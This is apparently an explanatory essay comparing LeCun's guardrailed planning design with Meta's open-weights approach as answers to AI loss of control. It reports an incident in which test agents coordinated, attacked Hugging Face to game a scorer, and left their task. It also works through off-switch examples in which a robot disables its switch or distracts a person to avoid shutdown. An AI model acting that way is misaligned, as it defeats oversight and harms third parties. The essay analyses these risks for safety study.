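# Open Weights and Safety by Design as Meta's Answer to Loss of Control of AI

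## The two remedies and who proposed them

Open weights and safety by design are two proposed remedies for the danger that people will lose control of advanced artificial intelligence. Both took shape at Meta. Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, argues for safety by design, holding that engineers can build machines that act only on the objectives people give them, within limits the machines cannot alter. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, favors open weights because he believes AI becomes safer when companies let anyone download their models, since more people can then find and fix the flaws. In 2026 he added that spreading AI widely keeps any one system or owner from dominating.

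The two remedies are separate proposals, and either man could be right even if the other is wrong. LeCun's remedy concerns how engineers build AI, while Zuckerberg's concerns who has access to it. LeCun now pursues his design at his own company, AMI Labs, and Meta builds language models of the kind he considers a dead end.

### What losing control means

Loss of control occurs when an AI system pursues goals its operators did not intend and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey that more than 100 experts helped prepare, uses the term only for severe cases, where regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely such cases are. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that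 monitoring will detect problems in time.

A milder case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents. These are programs that let a language model take actions on a computer over many steps. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. An oversight in the test made some of the tasks impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to message one another. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, without being asked to. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, although they recognised that the attack was outside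 their task.

This fits the first half of the definition well and the second half only partly. The agents worked together for days, but the attack wound down once many of their runs ended, far from the permanent loss of control that Bengio and colleagues describe.

LeCun sees nothing in it to worry about. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, and blamed sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". He has a point about the sandboxes, because the agents talked through a shared software store whose design did not keep its users apart. His claim about the agents is harder to find reassuring, because people who fear loss of control have in mind a machine that pursues a stated goal by unwanted means. Even if the agents were doing what OpenAI had asked,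 they used means that OpenAI did not want and that they themselves had recognised as out of bounds.

Bengio and colleagues say a severe loss of control would require three things: AI with the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it access and opportunity. In his comment on the July attack, LeCun blames the setting, but his own remedy addresses the tendency.

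Misuse, by contrast, is harm that a person causes on purpose with an AI system. If a criminal had aimed the same agents at Hugging Face, the damage might have looked identical, but the remedy would have been different. Bengio and colleagues treat the two dangers under separate headings, and so does *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Its priorities for open models include testing what happens when someone deliberately retrains one for harm, while its priorities for loss of control include checking that AI systems that supervise other AI systems can be trusted. The two dangers overlap in one case, since a person could instruct an AI system to escape human control.

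LeCun's remedy is mainly an answer to loss of control, because a machine that faithfully pursues the objectives people give it would still serve a bad owner unless a guardrail prevented it. Zuckerberg has offered openness as an answer to both loss of control and misuse, with a different argument for each, and much of the criticism he has met concerns misuse. Evidence about whether criminals abuse open models is little help in judging whether anyone could stop a machine with goals of its own.

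### A trained talker and a planning machine

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units. The model's weights are the numbers that record the strengths of the connections between these units. In pre-training, developers feed the network an enormous amount of text, have it predict each next token (a word or piece of a word), and adjust the weights when it predicts badly. In 2024 LeCun said developers usually used one to two trillion tokens. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has no particular standards of behavior.

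The next stage is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further to change its behaviour. Developers show the model examples of good answers, or reward the outputs that people prefer and penalise the others. Much of a model's refusal to help with things like weapons comes from this stage. These refusals and the filters that companies place around a model are its safeguards.

Developers shape the model's behaviour through examples and rewards rather than by writing down goals it must obey, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot fully predict the result. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

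LeCun's complaint starts from here. In the slides of a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, asked for systems that are controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning", and wrote that language models which produce one token after another "are not controllable". He backed this with a small formula. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, then an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

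P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer is correct about 37% of the time, and a 500-token answer less than 1% of the time.

This argument has held up poorly. The formula assumes that errors occur independently at a constant rate and can't be corrected, but a model that writes out its reasoning can correct its earlier mistakes. LeCun also listed "Reasoning, planning, math" among the things such models were not good for, but Bengio and colleagues record that reasoning models solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level a year later. The complaint about control can still hold without the formula, because a model may be excellent at mathematics while its good behaviour depends on habits picked up in training.

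LeCun's alternative, which he calls objective-driven AI, chooses its actions by planning. The machine first estimates the current state of the world. It then uses a world model, which predicts the state that follows from a given state and action, to work out where various sequences of actions would lead. Each predicted state gets a cost, a number that measures how bad it is, and the machine carries out the sequence with the lowest cost. One part of the cost measures the distance from the goal. The other part consists of guardrails, which are terms or constraints that the planner must respect whenever it chooses actions. LeCun describes these guardrails as "immutable".

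LeCun's own example is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. The planner's objective is to minimise the distance to Paris. Its upper level plans to get to the airport first, and a lower level plans to go down to the street and take a taxi. A guardrail would rule out plans that save time by, for instance, running somebody over. The world model he favours is a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts an abstract summary of what comes next rather than individual pixels or words.

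A language model's trained refusals are stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, so further training can erode them. A planner's guardrail is a separate term that the machine checks each time it acts. This difference is real but smaller than it sounds, because the planner's world model is also a trained network, and the guardrail can only be applied to the future that network predicts.

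### Open weights and open source

Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model and alter it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access to the models. Time magazine explained in 2024 that this lets the companies watch how people use the models and shut out bad actors. Meta released its Llama models with open weights, meaning that anyone could download them. A company that publishes weights cannot recall them or make people who have copies install a later fix.

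Meta called this "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of the term for software, objected. An open-source licence may not discriminate against persons, groups or fields of activity. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the organisation accused Meta of confusing the term with "resources available to some users under some conditions". It repeated the charge against the Llama 3 series in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, adding that newer licences exclude people in the European Union without explanation. Bengio and colleagues also do not count Llama as open source, because of the licence and because Meta did not release its training code.

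The choice of word bears on safety. Zuckerberg's case relies on the record of open-source software, which he says has been more secure because outsiders could inspect it by reading the instructions that programmers wrote. It is not obvious that people can inspect a model in the same way, because downloading its weights gives them billions of numbers, usually without the data and code that produced them.

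Meta's recent licences vary. In August 2026, the company released the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer, under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). Two months later, it released a far larger model, Muse Spark Open, under its own licence with some commercial limits.

### The two men and their break

In the late 1980s, LeCun built the convolutional neural network, which phone cameras and medical scanners still use. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. Forlini writes that LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about the risks of AI. During his 12 years at Meta, he supported both its open releases and his own proposal for safety by design. His 2024 slides advertise Llama 2 as "free & open", and the Open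 Source Initiative addressed its appeal over the Llama licence to both him and Zuckerberg. His support for both remedies is probably why people came to treat them as one.

Zuckerberg set out his case in a July 2024 letter, which Time quotes at length. On unintentional harm, he made the many-eyes argument that open systems are safer because more people can examine and improve them. On misuse, he argued that governments and large companies, which have more computing power, could use the same models to hold off wrongdoers who have less. In 2026 he made the balance-of-power argument that many competing AI agents, each serving its own user, will keep any one system from taking control.

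LeCun broke with Meta over language models. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data-labelling company Scale AI and made Scale's 28-year-old head, Alexandr Wang, the leader of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. LeCun now reported to Wang. Zuckerberg was pressing for the rapid release of language models after Llama 4 disappointed, according to Fortune (2025). LeCun, meanwhile, was saying in public that such models would never reason or plan as people do. Dina (2026) recounts in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun told Zuckerberg in November that he was leaving.

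Smith (2025) reported in December that LeCun's new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), aims to build AI systems that understand physics and have lasting memory. The company is based in Paris and raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a pre-money valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). LeCun and Meta parted on fairly good terms. He says he told Zuckerberg that he could do the work "faster, cheaper, and better outside of Meta", and Abdullahi reports in *Yann LeCun, Meta’s Former AI Chief, Launches $1B Startup* that Meta did not invest but the two companies were discussing a partnership.

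Meta built Muse Spark Open for coding and for long tasks that a model carries out by itself. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the company prepared the model for open release with "additional safety post-training". Post-training includes fine-tuning, which LeCun says safety should not depend on.

### What would count as an answer

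For LeCun's remedy to work, people have to be able to write guardrails that protect what they care about, even in situations nobody anticipated. The world model has to be accurate for every action the planner evaluates, or the planner will tend to choose actions that look good only because the prediction is wrong, a failure researchers call model exploitation. The design also has to deal with instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals give a capable agent the same reasons to stay running and gain resources. For example, a machine told only to reach Paris has some reason to avoid anyone who might switch it off on the way. And the finished machine has to be good enough that companies choose it over language models.

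Zuckerberg's remedy depends on different conditions. Outsiders with the weights would have to be able to find a hidden bad goal, which is harder to spot than a programming error, and their repairs would have to reach the copies already in use. The balance-of-power argument requires competing agents to be roughly equal in strength and to check one another. They might instead fail in the same way at the same time, or join forces. The agents of July 2026 joined forces, but they came from one company and faced the same kind of test, so they are a poor model of rivals that serve different users.

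The two remedies are also in tension, because if a company openly released one of LeCun's machines, whoever downloaded it could presumably edit the guardrails. Neither man resolves this in his short statement of his case.

Argument can test whether the promised safety follows from the design. It can show, for example, that a planner with fixed guardrails might still have reason to resist correction, but not how often a real one would. Experiments can measure how often small planners resist correction and how cheaply someone with the weights can strip a model's safeguards, but a result from a small planner may not carry over to a machine that can outthink its designers.

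Actual use has produced plenty of evidence about open weights, because people have been downloading Llama and its rivals for years, but very little about LeCun's remedy, because the systems in wide use are language models. Even the evidence on open weights needs careful interpretation, since a strong model may not be harmless just because a weak one was. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents were incapable of the sustained independent operation that loss of control would require, but five months later hundreds of agents kept a joint project going for days.

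## How LeCun's design is meant to keep a machine under control

LeCun set out his design in June 2022, three and a half years before he left Meta, in a position paper titled *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022). He admits in the paper that other researchers had already proposed almost all of its ideas. He adds a plan for combining them into one machine.

Most of the paper is about making machines more capable. LeCun asks why a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while a self-driving system may need thousands of trials just to learn to slow down in a bend. His answer is that people already have a model of how the world works, so they can predict that the car will skid without having to experience it. He mentions "safety guardrails" in a remark about a different problem. From 2023 he discussed safety much more in his talks and promised "steerable and safe"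 systems on a title slide, but the design he presented was still the one in the paper.

### The parts of the machine

A perception module turns signals from cameras and other sensors into an estimate of the current state of the world. The world model predicts the results of actions and fills in what the sensors missed. LeCun calls it the most complex part of the design, and thinks working out how to build and train one is the main obstacle to AI progress over the coming decades. The actor proposes sequences of actions, and a short-term memory records states and the cost assigned to each.

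LeCun describes the cost of a state as the machine's level of discomfort, and a cost module computes it in two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and measures how bad things are at that moment, much as pain and hunger do for an animal. The critic is a trained network that estimates future intrinsic cost. It learns by comparing its estimates for past states with the costs that followed. A robot whose battery will die before it gets back to its charger may have a low intrinsic cost for now, but a good critic would already estimate a high future cost.

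A configurator prepares the other modules for each task. It sets subgoals and decides how much each term of the cost counts. LeCun writes the intrinsic cost of a state *s* as a weighted sum:

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

Each IC term on the right is one drive, such as avoiding extreme heat, and each *u* is the weight on that drive. The drives are fixed, but the configurator can change the weights from task to task.

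Meta AI's plain-language account of the design, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, lists both damage to the machine and "violation of hard-coded behavioral constraints" as sources of intrinsic cost. A machine that adds the two together could, in principle, break a constraint to save itself from damage.

### One planning cycle

LeCun describes planning as a cycle of seven steps. A robot that has to carry a knife to a chopping board would go through them like this:

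1. The perception module estimates where the robot, the knife, the board and any people are, and the cost module scores that state.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of movements, perhaps a straight line to the board.
3. The world model predicts the states that those movements would produce.
4. The cost module scores each predicted state and adds up the scores.
5. The actor changes the movements to bring the total down, and the machine repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has settled on a cheap sequence.
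6. The robot carries out only the first movement, or the first few.
7. The memory stores the states and their costs, which later serve to train the critic, and the cycle begins again.

Engineers call this model-predictive control and have used versions of it since the 1950s. In the classical version, they write the equations of motion themselves, whereas LeCun's machine learns its world model from data. He also makes every module differentiable, so the machine can calculate how a small change in any movement would affect the total cost. In step 5, the actor can then use this calculation to adjust its movements to reduce the cost, instead of trying movements at random.

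Step 6 gives the design some protection against its own mistakes. If a child runs into the kitchen, the robot will have carried out only a small part of its plan before it starts the next cycle by looking at the room again. This doesn't help if the first movement does the harm.

The machine can also act without planning. In what LeCun calls Mode-1, a trained network maps the estimated state directly to an action without using the world model or the cost. He includes this mode because planning is slow and the machine can plan only one complex task at a time. The machine trains this network to copy the results of its planning, much as a person practises a movement until it becomes automatic.

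A network that copies safe plans will usually act safely, but it acts without a guardrail check. Its good behaviour then depends on what it learned in training, which is LeCun's complaint about language models. Engineers could add a quick check before each Mode-1 action, but this would reduce the speed that makes the mode useful.

### A price on danger, or a prohibition

In slides for a talk at MIT in July 2023, LeCun applies the guardrails to every state along the predicted path, so a plan with a dangerous middle still gets a bad score even if it ends well. Written out, the machine looks for the actions a₁ to a_T that minimise

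Σₜ [ C(sₜ) + w·G(sₜ) ], where sₜ = Pred(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

Here *t* runs from 1 to T, the number of steps the machine looks ahead, and s₀ is the current state. C is the task cost, G is the guardrail cost and *w* is its weight. With several guardrails, the sum contains a weighted term for each. Pred is the world model, so every state in the sum is a prediction.

Suppose the kitchen robot has two plans. The fast plan has a task cost of 2 but takes the knife close to a person, which adds a guardrail cost of 5. The slow plan goes around the table and has a task cost of 4 and a guardrail cost of 0.

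| How the guardrail enters | Fast plan | Slow plan | The robot picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty with weight 1 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 4 | Slow |
| Penalty with weight 0.2 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 4 | Fast |
| Hard constraint | Ruled out | 4 | Slow |
| Hard constraint, but the world model misses the person | 2 | 4 | Fast |

The robot's choice changes at a weight of 0.4, where both plans cost 4. In the second row, the guardrail correctly detects the danger and reports a cost of 5, but the robot still takes the dangerous route because the weight is too low. Raising the weight helps, but a high enough cost on the safe route can always outweigh a weighted penalty. Even at weight 1, the robot would choose the fast plan if the way around the table cost more than 7.

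Under a hard constraint, the machine rejects any plan whose guardrail cost exceeds a set limit, however well it would do the task, and picks the lowest-cost plan from those that remain. The weakness of this approach is that sometimes no plan remains. If people are standing on both sides of the table, the robot has no acceptable plan, so its designers need to have decided beforehand what it does then. Standing still is reasonable in a kitchen but would be dangerous for a car on a motorway.

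LeCun has not firmly chosen between penalties and hard constraints. His paper's formula is a weighted sum, but on the MIT slides he writes that guardrail costs "Implement constraints". The mathematics may be one reason to prefer penalties. He notes that a cost with sudden jumps may force the machine to stop following the slope and use other search methods, and a hard constraint creates such a jump. But someone who hears that a machine "must satisfy" its guardrails will probably imagine a prohibition, which a weighted sum does not provide.

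The last row of the table is a problem for both versions, because both rely on the world model's predictions. LeCun allows for uncertainty by having the world model produce several possible futures for the same plan. The machine can then plan for the average case or for the worst case. Say there is a 10% chance that somebody steps into the path of the knife, and the guardrail has weight 1. The fast plan then has an average cost of 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.5, so the robot takes it, and it would keep doing so until the chance reached 40%. A robot that plans for the worst case calculates a cost of 7 and goes around. But if it considers every conceivable future, there is always one in which somebody steps into the path, so it may never move.

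A world model can also make wrong predictions with high confidence. LeCun's MIT slides list "Planning with inaccurate world models" as an unsolved problem, along with preventing bad plans in uncertain parts of the space. Until both are solved, the design is open to model exploitation.

LeCun mentions one possible defence in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika in the journal *Dædalus*. He thinks future systems should be able to predict how reliable their own predictions are. But he wants this for the sake of curiosity, so that a machine that is unsure what an action will do takes the action and learns from the result. This is fine for his example of a baby dropping toys from a high chair, but a robot holding a knife should avoid actions whose results it can't predict. The designers would have to make sure that the guardrails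 override the curiosity.

### Why the intrinsic cost must not change

LeCun writes that the intrinsic cost "must be immutable and not subject to learning (nor to external modifications)". Otherwise, he says, the machine's behaviour might collapse or drift in a bad direction. Training adjusts a network to make some number smaller. If training could change the intrinsic cost module, the simplest way to lower its score would be to alter the module until it gave every state a score of zero, including one in which the machine had stabbed somebody.

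Unlike the intrinsic cost, which is fixed, the critic has to be trainable because it needs to learn which states lead to high intrinsic costs later. Checking its predictions against the actual intrinsic costs is supposed to keep it accurate.

But a fixed formula can still give different answers if its weights change, and the configurator sets the weights. In the kitchen example, cutting a weight from 1 to 0.2 was enough to make a safe robot dangerous. LeCun saw part of this problem. He suggests that the configurator should only adjust the weights on the intrinsic drives, because anything more complex "may make the basic drives of the agent difficult to control", including the guardrails. This restriction doesn't solve the problem, because changing a weight is enough to weaken a guardrail. Designers could forbid the configurator to lower the weight on a guardrail, or turn the guardrails into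 hard constraints, but he proposes neither in that passage. He also says less about the configurator than about any other module. He calls it "the most mysterious" of the parts he understands least, and leaves open how it would learn to divide a task into subgoals.

The intrinsic cost also depends on its input, a state that a learned perception module estimates or a learned world model predicts. In a JEPA, this state is an abstract list of numbers that leaves out details the model cannot predict. A guardrail about people has to be tied to the numbers that indicate a person. LeCun's paper describes a partial solution, although he proposes it for a different purpose. Designers can attach small networks that learn to predict quantities already known to be important, which pushes the system to keep that information. One such network might estimate the distance from the blade to the nearest hand.

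That seems workable, but the guardrail would then rely on a trained part that can make mistakes. Also, if the world model keeps learning after the designers freeze the guardrail, what the numbers represent may change, and the guardrail would still apply its old formula to them.

### What LeCun thinks language models lack

LeCun was still contrasting safety by design with fine-tuning in a February 2025 talk in Paris. *AMI not AGI?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, transcribes the talk.

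LeCun made his best argument against relying on fine-tuning in the conversation with Manyika. People can ask a language model an unlimited number of questions, but trainers can prepare it only for the common ones, and it may suddenly produce nonsense on the many unusual ones. LeCun was talking about wrong answers, but the argument also applies to safety, because a refusal learned from examples may fail on a request that resembles none of them. A planner calculates its guardrail cost for every plan, so a rule about the distance between a blade and a hand would apply even in a kitchen that no trainer had thought of, provided the machine recognised the hand.

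He also says that a pure language model does no search, meaning it never compares whole answers before committing to one. A planner considers an action before taking it, so a guardrail can reject the action first. This is an advantage, but companies can give it to language models too. LeCun grants that some systems already generate many answers and have a second network pick the best, though he calls this a very primitive form of search and says such systems are no longer pure language models. If the second network also rejected dangerous answers, it would do much of what a guardrail does. But it wouldn't predict consequences, because it would judge the text of the answer rather than the resulting state of the world.

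LeCun thinks language models are worst at prediction. He told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that they do not reliably understand physical laws or foresee the results of actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). He attributes this to their training on text. In his 2024 Harvard slides, LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has received about 20 million bytes a second through the optic nerves, or roughly 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes in all. The text used to train a large language model comes to about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, some 50 times less. The comparison is a poor guide to how much of the visual data is useful, since much of it is repetitive, as when a child looks at a wall. But it makes it plausible that a machine trained on video could learn things about knives and elbows that nobody has written down.

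LeCun also wrote in 2022 that giving a language model a goal on the fly was "essentially impossible", which is no longer true. People now do it routinely by typing the goal in plain words, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 pursued a goal for days. Such agents still lack a separate, protected place for the goal and its limits. The goal is part of the text the model reads, where other text can compete with it.

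LeCun also has a version of his design for conversation. On the MIT slides, the machine plans the content of an answer as an abstract representation, guardrail costs score the plan, and a language model turns it into words. He writes that minimising the costs "gives guarantees" and that the design doesn't need reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is fine-tuning based on people's ratings of a model's answers. But the guarantee covers only the planned representation. A language model still produces the words, and he says on the same slides that such models "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc."

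In Seoul, LeCun said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). According to a Chinese account of the same visit, 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), he said that clever prompts can get around a model's restrictions and that fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain it completely. The two statements are compatible if fine-tuning makes bad behaviour rarer without ruling it out. That criticism is weaker than the one on his slides, where he calls language models "doomed", and much easier to defend.

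### Guardrails he has specified and guardrails he has named

The paper gives many examples of what the intrinsic cost might contain, but no formulas for them. Some would be easy to build because engineers can buy sensors to measure them. For a robot, these include excessive force on its body, dangerous heat, chemicals or electricity, heavy power use and a low battery.

Most of them protect the robot, however. His other examples include a high cost for "wielding dangerous tools". That is also easy to measure, but it would penalize the kitchen robot for picking up the knife even when nobody was near. The designers want the robot to avoid hurting people, which is much harder to measure with a sensor.

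The social drives LeCun proposes are vaguer. The machine might seek human company, find praise rewarding and find human pain unpleasant, which he compares to empathy in social animals. The MIT slides list guardrails for factuality, toxicity and style. In August 2025, after Hinton suggested building something like maternal instincts into AI, LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of what he had been proposing for years. He named "submission to humans" and "empathy" as basic directives that designers should hard-wire.

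Nobody knows how to write submission or empathy as a function of a predicted state. A submission objective has to specify which humans the robot obeys, because its owner and the owner's guest may want different things. Submission can also conflict with empathy, for instance when somebody orders the robot to hurt a third person. In a weighted sum of the two, the outcome then depends on the weights. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the difficulty of the whole proposal lies in the intrinsic cost.

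Designers could have the machine try to learn such costs by watching people act and inferring what they seem to be aiming for. LeCun's paper describes this method, called inverse reinforcement learning, but he assigns the result to the trainable critic, and his 2023 slides still list learning cost modules as an unsolved problem. A team could presumably train an empathy cost and then freeze it, which would stop it from drifting but also preserve any errors from training. The guardrail would also be a trained network, with the same long tail of unfamiliar cases that LeCun gives as an objection to fine-tuning.

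### Why he expects the machines to obey

LeCun does not think the guardrails have to restrain a machine that is trying to take over. On the MIT slides, he calls the fear of takeover "a projection of human nature on machines" and writes that intelligence is not correlated with a desire to dominate, "even in humans". He says objective-driven machines "will be made subservient to humans".

LeCun is probably right that intelligence alone does not create a desire for power. Plenty of brilliant people have no interest in running anything, and a planner has only the drives its designers give it. But designers need to choose those drives carefully. LeCun's list for the intrinsic cost includes a reward for influencing the state of the world, which he suggests as a way to motivate agency. And people who worry about instrumental convergence expect a machine to seek control as a means to some harmless-looking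 goal, even if it doesn't want power for its own sake.

On the same slides, LeCun says people will align AI by trial and error, with tests in sandboxed systems. He adds that societies have long designed objectives for "human and superhuman entities", by which he seems to mean companies and other organisations, and that "It's called law making." The comparison gives his view some support, because laws do keep most companies in line most of the time. But laws work partly because courts can punish a company after the fact and legislators can close a loophole once somebody has used it, and both depend on the state remaining stronger than the company.

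In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun compares future AI systems to a staff of research assistants. He says they may be better than the scientist at solving problems, but "we will still be their boss". Professors do supervise students who are smarter than they are. In the conversation, LeCun doesn't explain what would make the machines follow the scientist's direction, and guardrails don't come up.

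LeCun's favourite comparison is with jet engines. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he argued that engineers made jet engines extraordinarily reliable through long refinement, and that AI guardrails will improve in the same way. 박 reports that in Seoul he said developing AI is safer than building jets, provided there are proper safety standards. He also called an AI takeover science fiction, arguing that present systems are not clever enough and that progress comes gradually, field by field, so no superhuman machine will appear overnight. According to 金融界, he admitted that getting a machine to check its safety constraints before it acts is not simple, but insisted that it is an engineering problem.

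The jet comparison is a good reply to anyone who demands a proof of safety before work begins. Nobody had a complete theory of safe jet engines in 1940, but people built them and learned from the failures. The comparison works less well for a machine that plans. A planner minimises its cost function, so if its guardrail has a flaw, it searches for conditions in which it can exploit that flaw, which a jet engine with a faulty turbine does not do.

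Refinement is also hard to reconcile with the requirement that nobody be able to modify the intrinsic cost. Engineers improved jet engines by taking faulty ones off the wing and changing them. If the first version of "submission to humans" turns out to be wrong, its designers will have to switch the machine off and build another, and whether the machine lets them will depend on that faulty version.

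## The case that built-in objectives would not be enough

A machine can have a reason to resist being switched off, even without any fear of death, if it has a goal and can predict that it won't reach the goal if somebody switches it off first. This is the simplest case of instrumental convergence. A robot that fetches coffee and a program that trades shares have different goals, but both do better if they keep running, and both could usually do more with extra money or computing power. Both also have a reason to stop people from changing their goals, since a machine with a new goal would no longer work towards the old one.

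If the thesis is right, designers can't rely on leaving out a desire for power, as LeCun hopes to do, because a planner could still seek power if it worked out that its other objectives required it.

### The exchange of 2019

*Don't Fear the Terminator*, a September 2019 Scientific American article by LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, gives an evolutionary explanation of why people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate. The two went together in our primate ancestors, but intelligence by itself "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". Zador and LeCun point to orangutans, which are highly intelligent and live mostly alone, and to female Asian elephants, which cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI never went through that process, so its intelligence can serve whatever goals people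 set.

LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where other researchers disputed it at length. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent whose actions move it between states and earn rewards. This agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch it off, and it has a button that switches off the person. The best strategy includes pressing the button, although nobody gave the agent hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

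LeCun replied that he understood the argument but thought it mattered only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He wrote that cars without brakes would kill people too, and asked why anyone would leave out the brakes. He also listed other defences in case the safeguards failed. The robot would have no reason to stay on once it had delivered the coffee, designers could add new terms to its objective when it misbehaved, and people could physically attack any machine. He also argued that a second machine, built only to neutralise the rogue one, would win every time if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

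Zador questioned whether killing the human would be a robot's best way to avoid being switched off. He argued that killing people is risky unless the robot is all-powerful, because other people will retaliate, and that an all-powerful robot would have endless gentler options, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell answered that he also wants to avoid a robot that nobody can ever switch off. Russell's argument is stronger, because Zador makes violence look unlikely but the robot he describes still has a motive to protect itself from its owners.

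LeCun was more persuasive about correcting objectives. He accepted that nobody can foresee every consequence of a fixed objective, and concluded that people must be able to update objectives, as they do with laws. He cited Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had since stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell said the example supported his own argument, because a company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people.

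Both were right about Facebook, since people do set bad objectives and do repair them when nothing stops them. LeCun thought the remaining disagreement was over the risk of accidentally building a very powerful machine whose objectives are both badly designed and impossible to modify. He thought designers would have to make two separate mistakes for this to happen. Instrumental convergence links the two, because preventing the repair would help a machine achieve its bad objective.

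Bengio, who tried to mediate, thought people would probably learn to handle the problem. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success and Russell was not. He also worried that more powerful agents would find loopholes more easily and leave people less time to react. In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said he had been hiding behind the belief that such machines were a long way off.

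LeCun wrote in the thread that until somebody had the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, they were all "arguing about the sex of angels". Less than three years later he published such a design, so critics can now address a specific one.

*Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun*, a later assessment of the thread, says that both sides made good points but that "confusion hangs thick in the air". Much of the confusion is about what the argument needs to assume. A numerical example makes this easier to see.

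### A robot with an off switch

Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody will switch a robot off before it finishes a job, and the penalty for not finishing is 100. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected penalty is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If it disables the switch, it always finishes, and its only penalty is 1 for the time and effort. A planner that minimises the expected penalty will therefore disable the switch.

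The robot's designers notice this and add a guardrail, a penalty of 1,000 for touching the switch. But the robot can distract the person instead, which works just as well and carries a penalty of 2.

| Plan | Cost without the guardrail | Cost with the guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 10 | 10 |
| Disable the switch | 1 | 1 + 1,000 = 1,001 |
| Distract the person | 2 | 2 |

The guardrail stops the robot from touching the switch, as its designers wanted, but the robot distracts the person instead. An absolute ban on touching the switch would have had the same result.

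In general, the robot gains from interfering whenever

p × L > c

Here *p* is the chance that somebody switches the robot off, *L* is what the robot loses by not finishing, and *c* is what it loses by interfering, including any guardrail penalty that applies. The designers raised *c* for one plan and left *p* × *L* at 10. They could also penalise distracting people, but the robot might then lock the door. It will interfere as long as it can find a plan that no guardrail covers and whose *c* is below 10. Richard Mallah, another participant in the 2019 thread, similarly said that there are too many caveats to add each one to an objective.

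So a planner can try to prevent its own shutdown without having a survival instinct, and a guardrail against one method does not remove the incentive. The example depends on several assumptions, so it does not show how often a real machine would be in this position.

The robot's world model has to include the switch, the person and what happens when the person reaches for the switch. The robot also has to think of the distraction and be able to carry it out. An ordinary coffee machine can do none of this. The robot's expected loss from being switched off also has to be greater than its loss from interfering. Russell's claim that any chance of being switched off, "however small", would be enough holds only if the robot loses nothing by interfering. If interfering loses it 1 point and being switched off would lose it 100, the chance has to be above 1%.

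Interfering also makes sense for the robot only if it is unlikely to backfire, which gives Zador's point about retaliation some force. Suppose people notice the distraction with probability *r* and always switch the robot off when they do. The expected penalty for the distraction is then 2 + 100*r*, which is less than 10 only if *r* is below 8%. A clumsy robot would leave the switch alone, but one that is good at manipulating people might not, so this protection gets weaker as machines become more capable.

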